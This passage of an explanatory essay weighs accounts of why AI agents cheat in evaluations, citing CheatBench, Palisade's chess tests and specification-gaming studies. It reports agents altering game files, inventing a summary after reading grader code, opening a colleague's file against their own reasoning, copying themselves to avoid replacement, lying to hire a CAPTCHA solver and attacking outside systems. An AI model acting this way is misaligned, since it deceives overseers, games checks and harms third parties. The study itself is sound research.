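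The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 cheated at an average rate of 48.8% across the nine kinds of task that CheatBench scores by what agents do, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 11%. If capability alone produced this kind of wanting, we would not expect the rate to fall so much from one model to its successor. But Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could suspect that Anthropic had removed the visible cases and left the underlying tendency in place.

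The online essay *Chess bots do not have goals* raises a more basic objection. When the only possible actions are legal chess moves, maximising any of many utility functions looks like trying to win, but few of them would still look like that in the real world. For example, one function might give 1 for checkmating the opponent on the board, and another 1 whenever a file records a win. Both rank every legal move identically, so training on chess alone cannot favour one over the other. The essay adds that any part of a chess network that represented the real world would be wasted, because it could have been used to analyse moves.

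One reply to the essay is that this is true of chess programs, but a general AI will not train on such a narrow task. Palisade's experiment partly supports this reply, because the models could take actions that score differently under the two functions, and o1-preview sometimes took the one that scores better only under the second. The experiment does not show that a single function explains o1-preview's behaviour across all its games. Chess programs remain a good illustration of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting, but they provide no evidence about which outcomes a broadly trained agent will aim at.

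### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", and that success in games is therefore weak evidence of what AI will do in the real world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their central claim that there is a long causal chain between increases in AI's abilities and effects on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

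This suggests that the danger from an agent depends heavily on the system around it. Palisade's result is consistent with this, because o1-preview could not have changed the game's files, whatever tendencies it had, if the researchers had given it an interface that accepted only legal moves. People decide what an agent can access, and they can change that without retraining it.

CheatBench also shows that a model's rate of cheating can depend heavily on the agent program it runs in. Phan and colleagues ran six models, each in its developer's agent program and in a general-purpose one. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate of cheating rose from 41.6% in Meta's program to 96.6% in the general one. In board games, the general program raised Claude Opus 5's rate from 0% to 26% but lowered Kimi K3's from 31% to 14%. A test of a model in one program is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

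This evidence is less reassuring than it may appear. Removing the command line isn't a general solution, because the companies want agents that can do useful work, and most of that work requires using a computer. Phan and colleagues also describe incidents in which agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. In such cases, few steps separated the ability from the harm, and the harm came before the system's release to customers.

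Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for AlphaZero, whose victories gave no reason to expect interference with a computer. The language-model experiments instead use chess to measure how a model behaves in an ordinary computing environment, and its strength at chess hardly matters. Office work and programming offer similar opportunities, and CheatBench finds similar behaviour there.

### Acting out the prompt

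Another explanation is that a language model continues the story its prompt begins. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever situation they are given and build on it. It applies this comparison to some well-known tests that people have said show deception or a will to survive.

In one of these, GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. The researchers had told it to hire someone and given it an invented human name. The essay argues that poor eyesight was simply a likely reason for a person to need such help, since the internet contains many accounts of people with that problem.

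In a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, a chatbot was told to achieve its goal at all cost and that nothing else mattered. A company message then told it that its replacement would not pursue the goal, and explained how it might copy itself. The chatbot, which was about to be replaced, copied itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that any intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it needs to survive, much as Omohundro's chess robot does. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disagrees. She says that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources so that nobody can stop them.

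If the models are playing a role, their behaviour should change with the scenario in the prompt. Cheating fell sharply after Phan and colleagues changed one sentence, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interfered with Palisade's games only after a hint. Both results fit this prediction well.

Palisade's main result fits less well. Its prompt did not tell the models to win at all costs, and seven models given the same scenario behaved very differently from one another. All seven had presumably learned from internet text that includes many stories about people cheating at chess, so imitation alone does not explain why o1-preview interfered and GPT-4o did not. The models' later training is a more likely explanation.

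Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that an agent with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role. The cause of the behaviour matters more for how people should respond, because a better prompt may remove behaviour that a prompt caused, whereas an agent with a lasting goal would look for another way to achieve it.

### A by-product of training

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced a high score. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* gives this as a possible reason for the results with o1-preview and R1, and Ladish told Time that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them to be "relentless". If a model sometimes passes a test in training by taking a shortcut and the checker does not detect it, training makes the shortcut more likely. The model may later take similar shortcuts when it is no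 longer being rewarded.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for this effect by comparing models before and after such training. They built eight settings that allowed specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an agent had to summarise an article, but the file was empty and the grader checked only the answer's format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the grading code in this setting and invented a summary.

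They tested four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, along with one other training method in one pair. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170% (a 50% increase would raise a rate from 20% to 30%). The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate reasoning written by models trained with reinforcement learning. The next smallest was 56%, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

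The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. We would expect this difference if the behaviour were a habit acquired in training, because these models had practised heavily on code and mathematics. A general desire for high scores would more likely produce similar increases across all tasks. Greater ability explains some of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to find a shortcut.

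Aiming at a score can also lead an agent to act outside its task. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates risks from advanced AI, and the safety group Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to understand how the automatic scorer worked (SC Magazine UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

This explanation does not necessarily contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to leave AI with aims its makers did not intend. A habit of satisfying checkers by any available means could develop into such an aim. An agent that invents a summary to satisfy a format checker resembles what Turner calls a reward optimiser, although nobody rewards it for this after training. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 demonstration in which Richard Qi and others trained agents in deliberately flawed environments. Some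 of these agents attacked third parties' systems in simulated tests to obtain higher rewards.

If agents found these shortcuts by comparing plans in their written reasoning, more reasoning should lead to more gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found only a weak effect. All six models they tested gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models did so at least as often with no written reasoning as at any other setting. Some of this behaviour therefore looks more like habit than the result of a search.

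An episode from CheatBench supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability, and its first seven designs failed. It found a colleague's submission and wrote that it should not look at or copy the submission, because this would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file. AlphaZero's search both compares moves and determines which one the program plays, whereas Claude Opus 5 took an action that its written reasoning had rejected.

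Palisade Research has since argued that researchers need to find out why AI systems act as they do and how training shapes their goals. Its experiments now systematically vary the prompt, the environment and the model version. It is also working with models whose weights are public, because it can read their full chains of thought and alter their activations. It hopes to extend these methods to the leading companies' models, which would require the companies' cooperation.
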